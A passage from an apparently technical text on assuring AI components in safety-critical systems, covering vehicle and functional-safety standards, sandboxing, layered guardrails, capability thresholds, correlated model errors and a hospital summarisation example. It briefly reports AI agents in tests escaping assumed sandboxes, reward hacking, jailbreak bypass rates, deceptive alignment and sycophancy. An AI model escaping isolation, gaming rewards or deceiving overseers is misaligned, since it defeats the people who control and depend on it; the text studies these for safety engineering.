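ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, avoids much of this difficulty by starting from the vehicle. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example, a detector of stop signs for a self-driving car on British roads. The engineers derive its requirements as follows:

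1. They decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, and use the number of signs the car will meet to work out the permitted chance of missing any one of them.
2. From the camera's frame rate and the design of the car's decision software, they work out in how many frames the detector has to find each sign.
3. From the car's maximum speed and its worst braking performance, they work out how far away it has to do so.
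4. They require the detector to find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A separate requirement covers false detections.
5. They translate these requirements into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position.
6. They list the conditions in which the detector has to reach this score.

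A calculation with invented figures shows how much step 3 depends on the car. If a car travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and brakes with deceleration a, its stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a).

With a reaction time of one second and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 63 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 129 metres from 90 km/h. A detector that works up to 80 metres is therefore good enough at 60 km/h but dangerous at 90 km/h.

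The conditions in step 6 also come from the car's intended surroundings. Hawkins lists rain, fog, glare, general light level, obscured signs and damaged signs, with three or four settings for each. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the training data must include every one that can occur.

The example also covers how far test results carry over. The developers start from a network trained for a self-driving truck and train it further on images from German roads. They remove signs that Britain doesn't use and add artificial images because the collection contains too little heavy rain. People not involved in development then assemble a separate set of test images. The chosen model's score stays above 0.90 with artificial haze up to a setting of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developers to report such limits to the engineers responsible for the whole car, who can then arrange other protection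 for thick fog.

The provider of a general-purpose model has no speed, camera or road to derive such figures from. ISO/PAS 8800 allows requirements based on assumptions, so it doesn't rule out developing an AI component out of context. But the assumptions would have to be as concrete as the 80 metres, and a provider would need a separate set for each kind of product.

TR 5469 leads to the same difficulty with test data. It gives four criteria:

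- The data cover every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis.
- They cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk.
- They are numerous and diverse enough for each of these situations.
- The results stay stable when an input varies in ways that a person would regard as the same case.

All four depend on a hazard analysis, which the provider can't carry out for an unknown product. The provider could assume the worst instead, as the makers of security chips do when they assume an attacker owns the chip. Bloomfield and Rushby find this plausible for foundation models and think governments and companies took roughly this approach in their commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They object that nobody explained how the participants chose the worst cases, while other studies of healthcare, law and education identify quite different hazards. For example,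 assuming that a user wants to build a weapon doesn't help a provider discover that its model confuses two doses.

TR 5469 is informative. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, on the same subject. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists Part 3, which gives examples of application, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

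### Evaluations and deviation classes

Providers test their models extensively before release. These tests include *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks, and *red teaming*, in which experts look for weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues consider them similar in concept to the analysis of a safety element out of context (SEooC), because in both cases somebody examines a component without knowing its final use.

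An SEooC supplier begins with an assumed requirement, such as switching off the outputs within ten milliseconds, whereas an evaluation usually begins with an ability, such as answering biology questions, and produces a score. McDermid and colleagues also point out that safety engineers may require fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions, known as jailbreaks, have succeeded in tens of per cent of tests. They add that the context of use determines whether such a rate is acceptable. A successful jailbreak may matter little in a product that only qualified chemists can use.

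To make evaluations more useful to integrators, they suggest that providers describe *deviation classes*, general ways a model departs from what people intended. One example is distributional shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training. Another is reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the intended task. The integrator then works out what each class could mean for the product. For instance, a company that moves a self-driving car from Germany to France would check whether the signs have the same appearance, meaning and size.

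The integrator could combine these classes with HAZOP, an established method that works through a list of guide words, much like the analysis of the steering column lock described earlier. For the model that reads prescriptions, the result might be:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model returns no dose | Treatment starts late |
| Commission | It returns a dose from a cancelled prescription | The patient receives a drug they should not have |
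| Too much | It reads 2.0 as 20 | Overdose |
| Other than | It returns yesterday's dose | Overdose or too little pain relief |

If the provider reported that its model sometimes confuses old and current values in the same document, the integrator would know to study the last row closely. The integrator could also replace the model with a small program that returns yesterday's dose in 1% of cases, and see whether the nurses or the rest of the system detect the error. McDermid and colleagues recommend tools for injecting such deviations, because manual analysis can't keep up with the number of applications and the pace of change.

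They describe the idea as speculative. A deviation is a departure from intended behaviour, which engineers can specify much more easily for a pump or a valve than for a general-purpose model. A deviation class also doesn't include a failure rate, so the integrator learns that the model may confuse old and current doses, but not whether this happens once in 100 prescriptions or once in a million.

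### New wordings and new versions

The last of the four criteria in TR 5469, stability, suggests a simple way to test whether a result carries over to new prompts. Suppose testers write each of 1,000 questions in ten different ways and the model answers 95% of the 10,000 prompts correctly. If the wording makes no difference, it answers 950 questions correctly in all ten versions. If the ten results for each question are independent, the expected number falls to

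1,000 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 599.

The average score is 95% in both cases. An integrator whose users phrase their questions freely needs to know which case applies.

Averages can also hide changes between versions. Suppose a provider *fine-tunes* the model, meaning that it trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. Each version gets 50 of 1,000 test questions wrong, but 30 of the new version's errors are on questions the old version answered correctly. The score is unchanged, yet a guard the integrator designed around the old errors may miss the new ones. Both versions therefore have to answer the same questions, and the provider has to publish the result for each question.

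The structure of a trained model gives reason to expect such changes. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design measures against different risks so that they don't interfere with each other and can be tested separately. ISO/IEC warns that this is not possible when the measures consist of training data. Examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions may also change how it answers harmless questions about medicines. Partitioning on a shared aircraft computer keeps the evidence for unaffected applications valid after a change, but a trained model has no comparable partitions between its abilities.

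### Limiting what the model can reach

An integrator can also assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which a program can use only the files, tools and network connections on a list. Its guarantee has the same form as memory protection:

For every command that the model issues, the command can change only what the list permits.

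The guarantee depends on the list and the sandbox, not on the model's training or the prompt. If the list includes a server with internet access, the model may reach the internet through it. In 2026, AI agents under test at several laboratories reached outside systems when the isolation their testers had assumed did not hold. An integrator therefore has to check the isolation on the actual installation, as a car maker checks a chip supplier's assumptions of use.

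TR 5469 gives considerable credit for isolation that works. It grades the use of AI by its effect on a *safety function*, the part of a system that prevents a particular hazard. The first two columns below follow the report, and the third applies its levels to the syringe pump:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within a safety-related system | A model decides when to stop the pump |
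| A2 | Works within such a system but can't make automatic decisions | A model helps to diagnose faulty sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development | A model writes code for the pump |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model suggests the rate, and a separate limiter blocks dangerous ones |
| D | Unable to affect the safety function, because it is isolated | A model answers the patient's questions on a separate computer |

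The report also sorts AI technology into classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing safety standards and Class II with additional methods. When the report appeared in January 2024, nobody knew a sufficient set of methods for Class III. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III, so a model that accepts any request probably belongs in Class III. If so, there is no recognised way to assure it at levels A to C. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class, even if the model keeps learning in use.

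Few companies would buy a model for a hospital and give it only level D work. At level C, the model's quality still affects the patient, even if the limiter never changes. Suppose the model suggests a dangerous rate f times a year and the limiter fails to block such a rate with probability q. Dangerous rates then reach the patient

f × q

times a year. With f = 10 and q = 1/1,000, that is once in 100 years. If a new version of the model makes ten times as many dangerous suggestions, it is once in ten years.

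The limiter also blocks only rates that would be dangerous for any patient. Suppose the prescription lists yesterday's dose as 4 mg per hour and today's as 2, and the limiter allows up to 5. If the model returns 4, it breaks no sandbox rule, overwrites no memory and stays within the limit, but the patient receives twice the prescribed dose.

### Layers of protection

Bloomfield and Rushby advise engineers to trust the AI part as little as possible. They do not believe developers can show that a learned model will almost never fail, so they would surround it with *guards*, simpler components that watch its behaviour and step in when necessary. A guard may use some AI, for example to recognise other vehicles, but then it needs a simpler guard of its own, and the last guard in the chain is conventional software that engineers can fully assure. They compare this with the older methods for using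 off-the-shelf software in critical systems, such as the wrappers described earlier.

A guard can be much simpler than what it protects. A nuclear reactor's protection system can keep the reactor within a safe region using only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without detailed knowledge of the core. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a region a *viability domain*. By contrast, the company and government frameworks they examined mostly relied on adjusting the model itself to reduce risk, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

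Developers of language models usually call such protections *guardrails*. University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) introduces a white paper by McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli and suggests that the popular idea of guardrails may be too simple. The white paper draws on safety engineering to propose layers of protection for general-purpose models, so that safety never depends on a single control. *Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (2024) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but together they are meant to be a robust defence because a failure gets through only where the holes line up.

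How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests and each filter misses one dangerous answer in ten. If the filters fail independently, two of them reduce the rate to one in 100,000 and three to one in a million. But suppose that a share b of the dangerous answers gets past every filter of this kind. If p is the model's own rate of dangerous answers, the remaining rate can't fall below

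p × b.

With b = 5%, that is one in 20,000, however many filters the integrator adds.

Shared failures are likely when a model checks its own work, as with the code and tests for the steering column lock. McDermid and colleagues point out that even different models are likely to have similar limitations if trained on the same data. They are especially doubtful about safety arguments that rely on one AI system to assure another. Deliberate attacks can also cause shared failures. ISO/IEC reports that inputs designed to cause errors in one model often cause errors in models with a different structure too, and that combining several models does not always make a system robust.

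An integrator can estimate b by giving the same dangerous answers to all the filters and counting those that every filter misses. Testing each filter separately can't measure b. The integrator can also choose layers that work on different principles, such as a language model that compares the dose with the prescription, a fixed dose limit for the drug, and a pharmacist who checks the prescription without seeing the model's answer.

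Adding layers doesn't remove the need for a specification. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, a system can tolerate faults only if its requirements are defined well enough for it to recognise an error. A conventional guard can detect that a rate is above 5 mg per hour, but it can detect that a permitted rate is yesterday's only if it has another source for today's rate.

### Making the task narrow enough

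An integrator doesn't need a specification of everything a model can do. It needs one for a single use, and can choose that use so that most of the answer is easy to check. The prescription reader could work like this:

1. The model returns a dose, a unit and the exact place in the prescription where they appear. Software enforces this format by removing, at each step, every next word that would break it.
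2. A conventional program confirms that the dose and unit really do appear at that place.
3. Another program divides the dose by the concentration of the drug in the syringe. For 2 mg per hour and 1 mg per millilitre, the pump runs at 2 millilitres per hour.
4. The limiter blocks any dose outside the range for the drug.

If the conventional programs work correctly, the pump never runs on a dose that is absent from the prescription or outside the permitted range, whatever the model returns. This guarantee holds for every prompt and every version of the model, much as a kernel's guarantee holds for every program. The integrator can therefore replace the model without repeating this part of the argument.

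The model can still choose the wrong dose from the text. But pharmacists can mark the correct dose on a few thousand real prescriptions, which gives the testers a clear definition of an error. If the sample represents the hospital's prescriptions, the bound for failure-free use applies to that version of the model. Other versions need new tests, but only of whether they choose the correct dose.

Engineers can combine such results for a longer chain of steps. If the steps have error probabilities e₁ to eₖ, the probability that at least one of them goes wrong is at most

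e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ,

whether or not the errors are independent. The testers have to measure each step on the inputs it will receive from the one before. A model that reads typed text almost perfectly may do worse on the output of a scanner that confuses 1 and 7.

Supporters of "guaranteed safe" AI want to go further and prove that a system's behaviour is safe. They would write a formal safety specification and a mathematical model of the world, and have a verifier check the AI system against both. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the attempt but find that it explicitly covers only three of their eight steps: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verification. It leaves out hazard analysis and the check that the requirements deal with every hazard. A proof that the prescription reader meets its specification would be of little use if nobody had identified yesterday's dose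 as a hazard.

Providers could publish a list of narrow tasks for each model version, such as finding a date in a typed English letter. Each entry would give the permitted inputs, the output format and a measured error rate. This would be the closest equivalent to a kernel's list of services. It would suit common tasks best, because the provider has to pay experts to mark the answers for each task.

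Narrowing the task also removes some of the reason to buy a general-purpose model. The hospital could prevent confusion between old and new doses by using a form with a single dose field, but then a simple program could read the form without any AI. The best candidates for a foundation model are tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a model could propose the timetable for a shared aircraft computer, and a qualified tool could confirm that no two windows overlap and that every application responds in time. The aircraft maker would then need no evidence about how the model arrived at the timetable.

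## Whether a foundation model should be assessed without a use in view

A provider puts a foundation model on sale before most integrators have chosen their tasks. Researchers disagree about whether to assess the model's safety at that point or wait until each product exists, partly because they have different harms in mind.

### Safety as a property of the system in use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the recipient to a harmful website. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click on a link, and a marketing department could send much the same text. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never receives. A provider therefore could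 not stop its model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons and disinformation. Most of a weapon builder's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, and the hard steps happen in a laboratory. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that most defences belong where the harm occurs, such as in email scanners and lists of known harmful websites.

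A simple formula shows when their argument holds. Suppose a share m of the requests that look alike come from people who intend harm. Let H be the extra harm that an answer lets such a person do, and B the benefit of an answer to anyone else. Refusing all these requests does more good than harm if

mH > (1 − m)B.

If one email request in 10,000 is for phishing, H has to be about 10,000 times B. A criminal can write a phishing email without a model, so the extra harm is unlikely to be that large.

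The essay allows two exceptions, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. In both cases the output itself is the problem, whatever the user does with it, so m is close to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed a third exception, sexual images of people who had not consented, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because this inconveniences legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would, so B in the formula is small.

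The formula also allows for an exception. For help with a biological weapon, m may be tiny, but H could be enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make this exception in their essay because they consider H small, since the information is already on the internet. They were judging the models of early 2024, and their judgement can become false as models improve.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They think it makes sense to study the model itself when people rely on it for legal or medical advice. Their argument is therefore not a reason for a provider to skip measuring how often its model gives wrong answers.

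Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. The reply concerns where to put safeguards. A provider can train a model to refuse certain requests, but whether the refusals are enough may still depend on the product that uses the model.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, from the University of York, keeps the whole system as the subject of the safety case. One example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The engineers started from a clinical hazard, a sudden large change in the dose of a drug that controls blood pressure. The first version recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The engineers then gave the model information about dose changes and penalised large ones during training,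 and the share fell to 8%. They could choose that penalty only because they knew the drug and the patients. A company that rents a foundation model may know the hazard equally well, but it can't redo the provider's training.

The York researchers say that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own. Someone using one to make a weapon, for example, would also need malicious intent and materials. But they make an exception for abilities that would be worrying in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight. They advise developers to make sure models do not show these behaviours, and to assess the safety risk as soon as the use is known.

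### Harms that no integrator controls

An assumption of use works because the integrator wants a safe product and is accountable for it. Someone who wants to build a weapon has no reason to respect the provider's conditions. Sometimes there is no integrator. The OpenAI agent that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was being tested and was not part of any product.

Developers deal with such harms through *capability thresholds*. They name dangerous abilities, test each new model for them, and add safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. McDermid and colleagues describe the 2024 versions of two such frameworks, neither of which required the company to know which products would use the model. Google DeepMind's covered four abilities: acquiring resources to run more copies of itself, helping with biological threats, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For biological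 threats, the test was whether the model would let non-experts develop known threats or experts develop new ones. OpenAI's framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and the company rated its o1 model low or medium in each.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, count at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. They also report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025. The companies' pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. This weakens the case for treating H as small, though it doesn't prove that the models would have helped.

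McDermid and colleagues compare these dangers to what aviation engineers call *particular risks*, single failures with far-reaching consequences. Their example is an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. They still hold that nobody can assess an ability's benefit or risk without knowing its application. For example, a model that acquires extra computers might use them to produce pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer.

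Attack potential is a score for the skill, time and equipment an attacker needs. It is a closer precedent for these harms than an assumption of use, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's cooperation. Google DeepMind's distinction between experts and non-experts follows similar reasoning. But a chip's score measures how hard the chip is to break, whereas a capability threshold concerns how much easier the model makes an attack on somebody else, so an assessor needs to know both.

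Suppose effort can be measured in points that add up. Let e₀ be the effort an attack takes without the model, e₁ the effort with its help, and j the effort of getting past its safeguards. The model makes the attack easier if

j + e₁ < e₀.

Take invented values of e₀ = 40 and e₁ = 28. If bypassing the safeguards takes 3 points of work, the attacker's total is 31 points instead of 40. If it takes 15, the total is 43, and the attacker does better without the model. The difference e₀ − e₁ corresponds to what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. They recommend measuring it, so both sides of the dispute could use the same tests.

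At present, j seems to be low. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who can try ten times still get past safeguards about half the time. In open-weight models, retraining on fewer than 100 examples has undone training meant to remove harmful knowledge.

The comparison with chips has weaknesses. An evaluator can tell whether a chip has revealed its key. It is harder to tell whether a model has helped with a weapons project, because a patient attacker can split the project into questions that each look harmless. The model then has nothing to refuse, and j is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest looking for misuse across all the requests from one account, which is easier than judging each request separately, but this works only if somebody monitors the computers that run the model.

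The other weakness is that a well-meaning integrator can change the result. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after developers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Adding tools can also lower e₁. A provider that publishes a rating therefore still needs assumptions of use for its honest customers, such as that they don't retrain the model or remove its filters.

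### Connecting the model's safety case to the product's

McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case in modules, with general claims about the model at the bottom and claims about its use above them. One application they mention is a language model fine-tuned to plan voyages for ships without a crew. The claims below are invented to show how the modules might apply to such a ship:

| Module | Possible claim | Who could support it |
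|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The risks and benefits are fairly shared among the people affected | Ship operator |
| Whole system | A separate depth alarm stops the ship before it runs aground | Shipbuilder |
| Model for this purpose | At least 999 in 1,000 planned routes avoid shallow water | Company that fine-tunes the model |
| General-purpose model | The model gives no usable help with weapons | Provider |

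The first three claims are related, because the alarm has to catch the routes that the model gets wrong. The provider's claim doesn't support any of them. To connect the modules, the provider would also have to report deviation classes, such as confusing places with similar names. The company that fine-tunes the model could then test for that confusion with real port names.

McDermid and colleagues also discuss four arguments that other researchers have proposed for advanced models. Each would reach the ship under different conditions:

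- **Inability:** the model can't cause the harm. This holds on the ship unless fine-tuning or new tools add the missing ability.
- **Control:** safeguards prevent the harm. The operator has to keep the same safeguards or justify others.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. Somebody has to show that this is also true for the ship's inputs.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe. The adviser may share the model's blind spots.

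Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a third party may update the model outside the system owner's control. They propose reusable argument patterns for handling such updates.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine the provider's part of the argument in more detail in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticise existing safety cases for advanced models because these mostly argue, at release, that tests found no dangerous behaviour. They write that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash when tested.

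Their own example starts from the claim that the model does not lead to a catastrophe. It considers two dangers, help with weapons and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, they look for evidence from development, deployment and later use. The reasoning about weapons goes roughly like this:

1. The training data contain information relevant to weapons, and there are too many data to remove all of it.
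2. The developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it refuses harmful requests. This method is imperfect.
3. The developer adds another training method, deliberative alignment, to reduce the remaining risk.
4. Whoever is responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what is left.

The developer might, for example, accept the risk that training on people's ratings makes the model more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with its users. This hardly matters for a claim about catastrophes. But if a ship's operator suggests a dangerous shortcut, a sycophantic model may plan it, and people at sea would bear the risk that the developer accepted. In a safety manual, the developer would tell the integrator about such a known limit, but Feakins and colleagues do not extend their argument from the model to products.

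They also object to separate safety cases for stages such as the first round of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The modules in the table separate the model from its use, but they have a similar problem. If the provider retrains the model to refuse more questions about weapons, its routes may also change.

### One flaw in many products

A flaw in a foundation model can reach many products at once, as ROCA and EUCLEAK did. Suppose 100 transport companies use AI systems to take bookings, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious breakdown in a given year. On average, one system breaks down per year. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the systems run on one model and a flaw in it stops them together, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail that year. Each company calculates the same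 1% either way, so the difference doesn't appear in its own safety case. It matters to passengers, who can switch to another company only if that company's system still works.

McDermid and colleagues use a similar example, in which the booking systems for all forms of transport fail in the same way at the same time. A shipping regulator has neither the legal power nor the staff to deal with risks outside its field. They suggest that national AI regulators look for such shared risks and leave narrower ones to each industry's regulator.

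Buying from different providers helps only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

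Other studies measure the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, and an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. The tasks and measures differ, so a buyer who wants two independent models has to compare them on its own task.

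Models with a common origin often make more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two grading models trained from the same base model and differing only in their random starting point, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that interpret images and finds correlations of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. Together, the 17 carried only about as much statistical weight as three independent models. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studies estimates of unknown quantities, finds no clear difference between related and unrelated models.

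Buyers may not know which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Better models do not necessarily solve the problem. In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, in which 254 programs were too slow because of the same fault. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

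All these figures come from models, not finished products, whose makers add their own instructions, documents and checks. Kim and colleagues came closer to real use by simulating 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of the agreement between rankings may be justified, because all the employers had the same job description and some applicants were probably unsuitable.

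Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that relying on one algorithm makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere. They also show that a single system combining several algorithms can do at least as well as using those algorithms separately. A shared model can also have practical advantages. If it fails half as often as the other models, it halves the expected number of failures, and the provider can correct it for everyone at once. Sharing a model is then worthwhile if each failure does the same damage whether or not others happen, but less so for the transport companies, whose passengers depend on having alternatives.

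Rare flaws are also hard for individual integrators to find. Suppose a flaw causes one failure per million requests, and 1,000 integrators each send 100,000 requests a year. Each would average 0.1 failures a year, and about nine in ten would see none in a given year. Most of the others would see a single odd answer, which they may dismiss as chance. A provider or regulator that collected their reports would have about 100 cases a year to investigate.

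## One summarising model in two hospital systems

Suppose a provider offers a foundation model for summarising clinical notes, and two hospitals want to use it. All figures about the provider and the hospitals are illustrative. The provider defines a *serious omission* as leaving out an allergy, a current medicine or a recent change of dose, and it supplies this short safety manual:

| Item | Content |
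|---|---|
| Assumed requirement 1 | At most 1 summary in 500 has a serious omission |
| Assumed requirement 2 | Every medicine and dose in the summary also occurs in the note |
| Assumption of use 1 | Notes are typed and in English |
| Assumption of use 2 | Notes are no longer than 3,000 words |
| Assumption of use 3 | A doctor reads the note and corrects the summary before anyone acts on it |
| Assumption of use 4 | The hospital uses version 1.3 with the supplied instructions |
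| Known failures | The model can miss an allergy mentioned only in passing, give an old dose when the note also contains a new one, or list a medicine that the patient has stopped taking |

The first requirement depends on a measured error rate. A conventional program can enforce the second, but it would still accept an old dose, as with the prescription reader described earlier.

Each hospital compares the manual with its own system, as the power steering maker did with the chip. Both hospitals aim for no more than 1 in 10,000 summaries to go into use with a serious omission.

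### Hospital A: a doctor checks every summary

Hospital A meets all four assumptions. Suppose its doctors catch 80% of the serious omissions. The remaining rate is

1/500 × 0.2 = 1/2,500,

which is four times the target. The hospital therefore adds an automatic check, in which a second language model compares the corrected summary with the note. In tests, the check catches 75% of serious omissions. If it also catches 75% of those that the doctors miss, the hospital just reaches its target:

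1/2,500 × 0.25 = 1/10,000.

Testing the check by itself can't show that this condition holds. In 500,000 notes, the model makes 1,000 serious omissions. The doctors miss 200 of them and the check, on its own, would miss 250. The result depends on how many omissions are in both groups:

| Omissions missed by both | Remaining rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 50 (independent misses) | 1 in 10,000 |
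| 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 200 (the check misses everything the doctors miss) | 1 in 2,500 |

A correlation of only 0.29 between the two sets of misses is enough to produce the third row.

Such a correlation can arise because some omissions are hard for both the doctors and the check to catch. Suppose half of the omissions are easy, and the doctors and the check each miss 5% of those. Of the hard half, the doctors miss 35% and the check misses 45%. Overall, the doctors still miss 20% and the check 25%, but 8% of all omissions now get past both, instead of 5%, and the rate of omissions that remain is 1 in 6,250.

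Doctors may also rely on the check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. If a false all-clear lowered the catch rate of Hospital A's doctors from 80% to 60%, 1 omission in 5,000 summaries would remain. The hospital can avoid this by running the check only after the doctor has finished.

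*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on whether people and automatic checks miss the same things. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of AI-written summaries, 37 of them with automatic flags on likely omissions. The flags covered 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians who had the flags found about half of the rest. Clinicians working without flags found 50.4% of all omissions. The omissions that the checker missed were therefore apparently no harder for people to find, as we would expect if people and the checker miss things independently.

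This is weak evidence, because the clinicians were co-authors of the study and the margins of error are wide. The study also used a model from the same family as the checker to determine what counted as an omission, so the figures may leave out facts that both models missed.

### Hospital B: summaries go straight into the medication list

Hospital B wants to feed the summaries directly into the lists from which nurses give medicines. No doctor reads the note first, so the third assumption fails. With the same model and the same automatic check, the remaining rate is

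1/500 × 0.25 = 1/2,000,

or five times the target. The provider's figure of 1 in 500 is as true here as in Hospital A.

The target itself may be too lenient for Hospital B. A doctor in Hospital A who doubts a summary can go back to the note, but a nurse in Hospital B may have only the list. Bedi and colleagues recommend tolerating fewer missed errors in discharge medication plans than in summaries that the reader still checks against the source.

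Hospital B could add a measure that catches at least 80% of the omissions left by the automatic check. A pharmacist who compares every list with the note might achieve this, but would be doing the work the hospital had hoped to avoid. A conventional program could instead compare the list with the pharmacy's records and hold back any list that lacks a recently dispensed medicine. If this caught 90% of the remaining omissions, the rate would fall to 1 in 20,000. Because the program uses different data, it is less likely to fail on the same notes as a language model. But it can't detect that the list lacks a medicine a doctor started that morning if the note is the only record of it. The hospital would also need a separate source for allergies.

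Another option is to narrow the model's task to proposing changes to the existing list for a prescriber to confirm. If the model overlooked a medicine already on the list, the medicine would stay there. A missed change would still be dangerous, because a patient might keep receiving a blood thinner that their doctor had stopped. The hospital could also accept only notes with a separate medicines section and have a program confirm that every line of that section reaches the list. But then, as with the single-field prescription form, the hospital might not need the model.

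If neither option is good enough, Hospital B should reject the model for this use. Its staff would then keep compiling lists by hand, which also produces errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters found inaccuracies in both kinds of summary and gave the AI's version the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases. Hospital B should therefore measure its current error rate before deciding.

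### Omission rates in published studies

Most published omission rates are higher than 1 in 500, although few studies count only serious omissions. The closest comparison is *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe, a program that drafts a note from a recorded consultation. They assessed 356 of its 7,545 drafts. In 64 of these (18%), the scribe left out something the physician would have included. The physicians rated the possible harm from 7 of the omissions (2% of the assessed drafts) at 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

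Two per cent, or 1 in 50, is ten times the rate in the example. With only seven cases, the true rate could be between about 0.8% and 4%, but even 0.8% is four times the example's rate. The physicians judged drafts from their own clinics, and scribes may have improved since 2024.

More recent results also suggest that 1 in 500 is optimistic. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite their own survey of three commercial scribes across 142 acted or scripted consultations. The survey found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines, the information Hospital B needs most. The researchers work for a company that runs automatic checks of this kind, and the survey did not limit its count to dangerous errors.

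Longer records seem to be harder to summarise. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays. Their program selected up to ten likely omissions from each summary, and two clinicians reviewed them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary as clinically meaningful, which is a lower bar than "serious". The records in the full data set averaged about 580 sentences, so many would probably exceed the 3,000-word limit in the example's safety manual.

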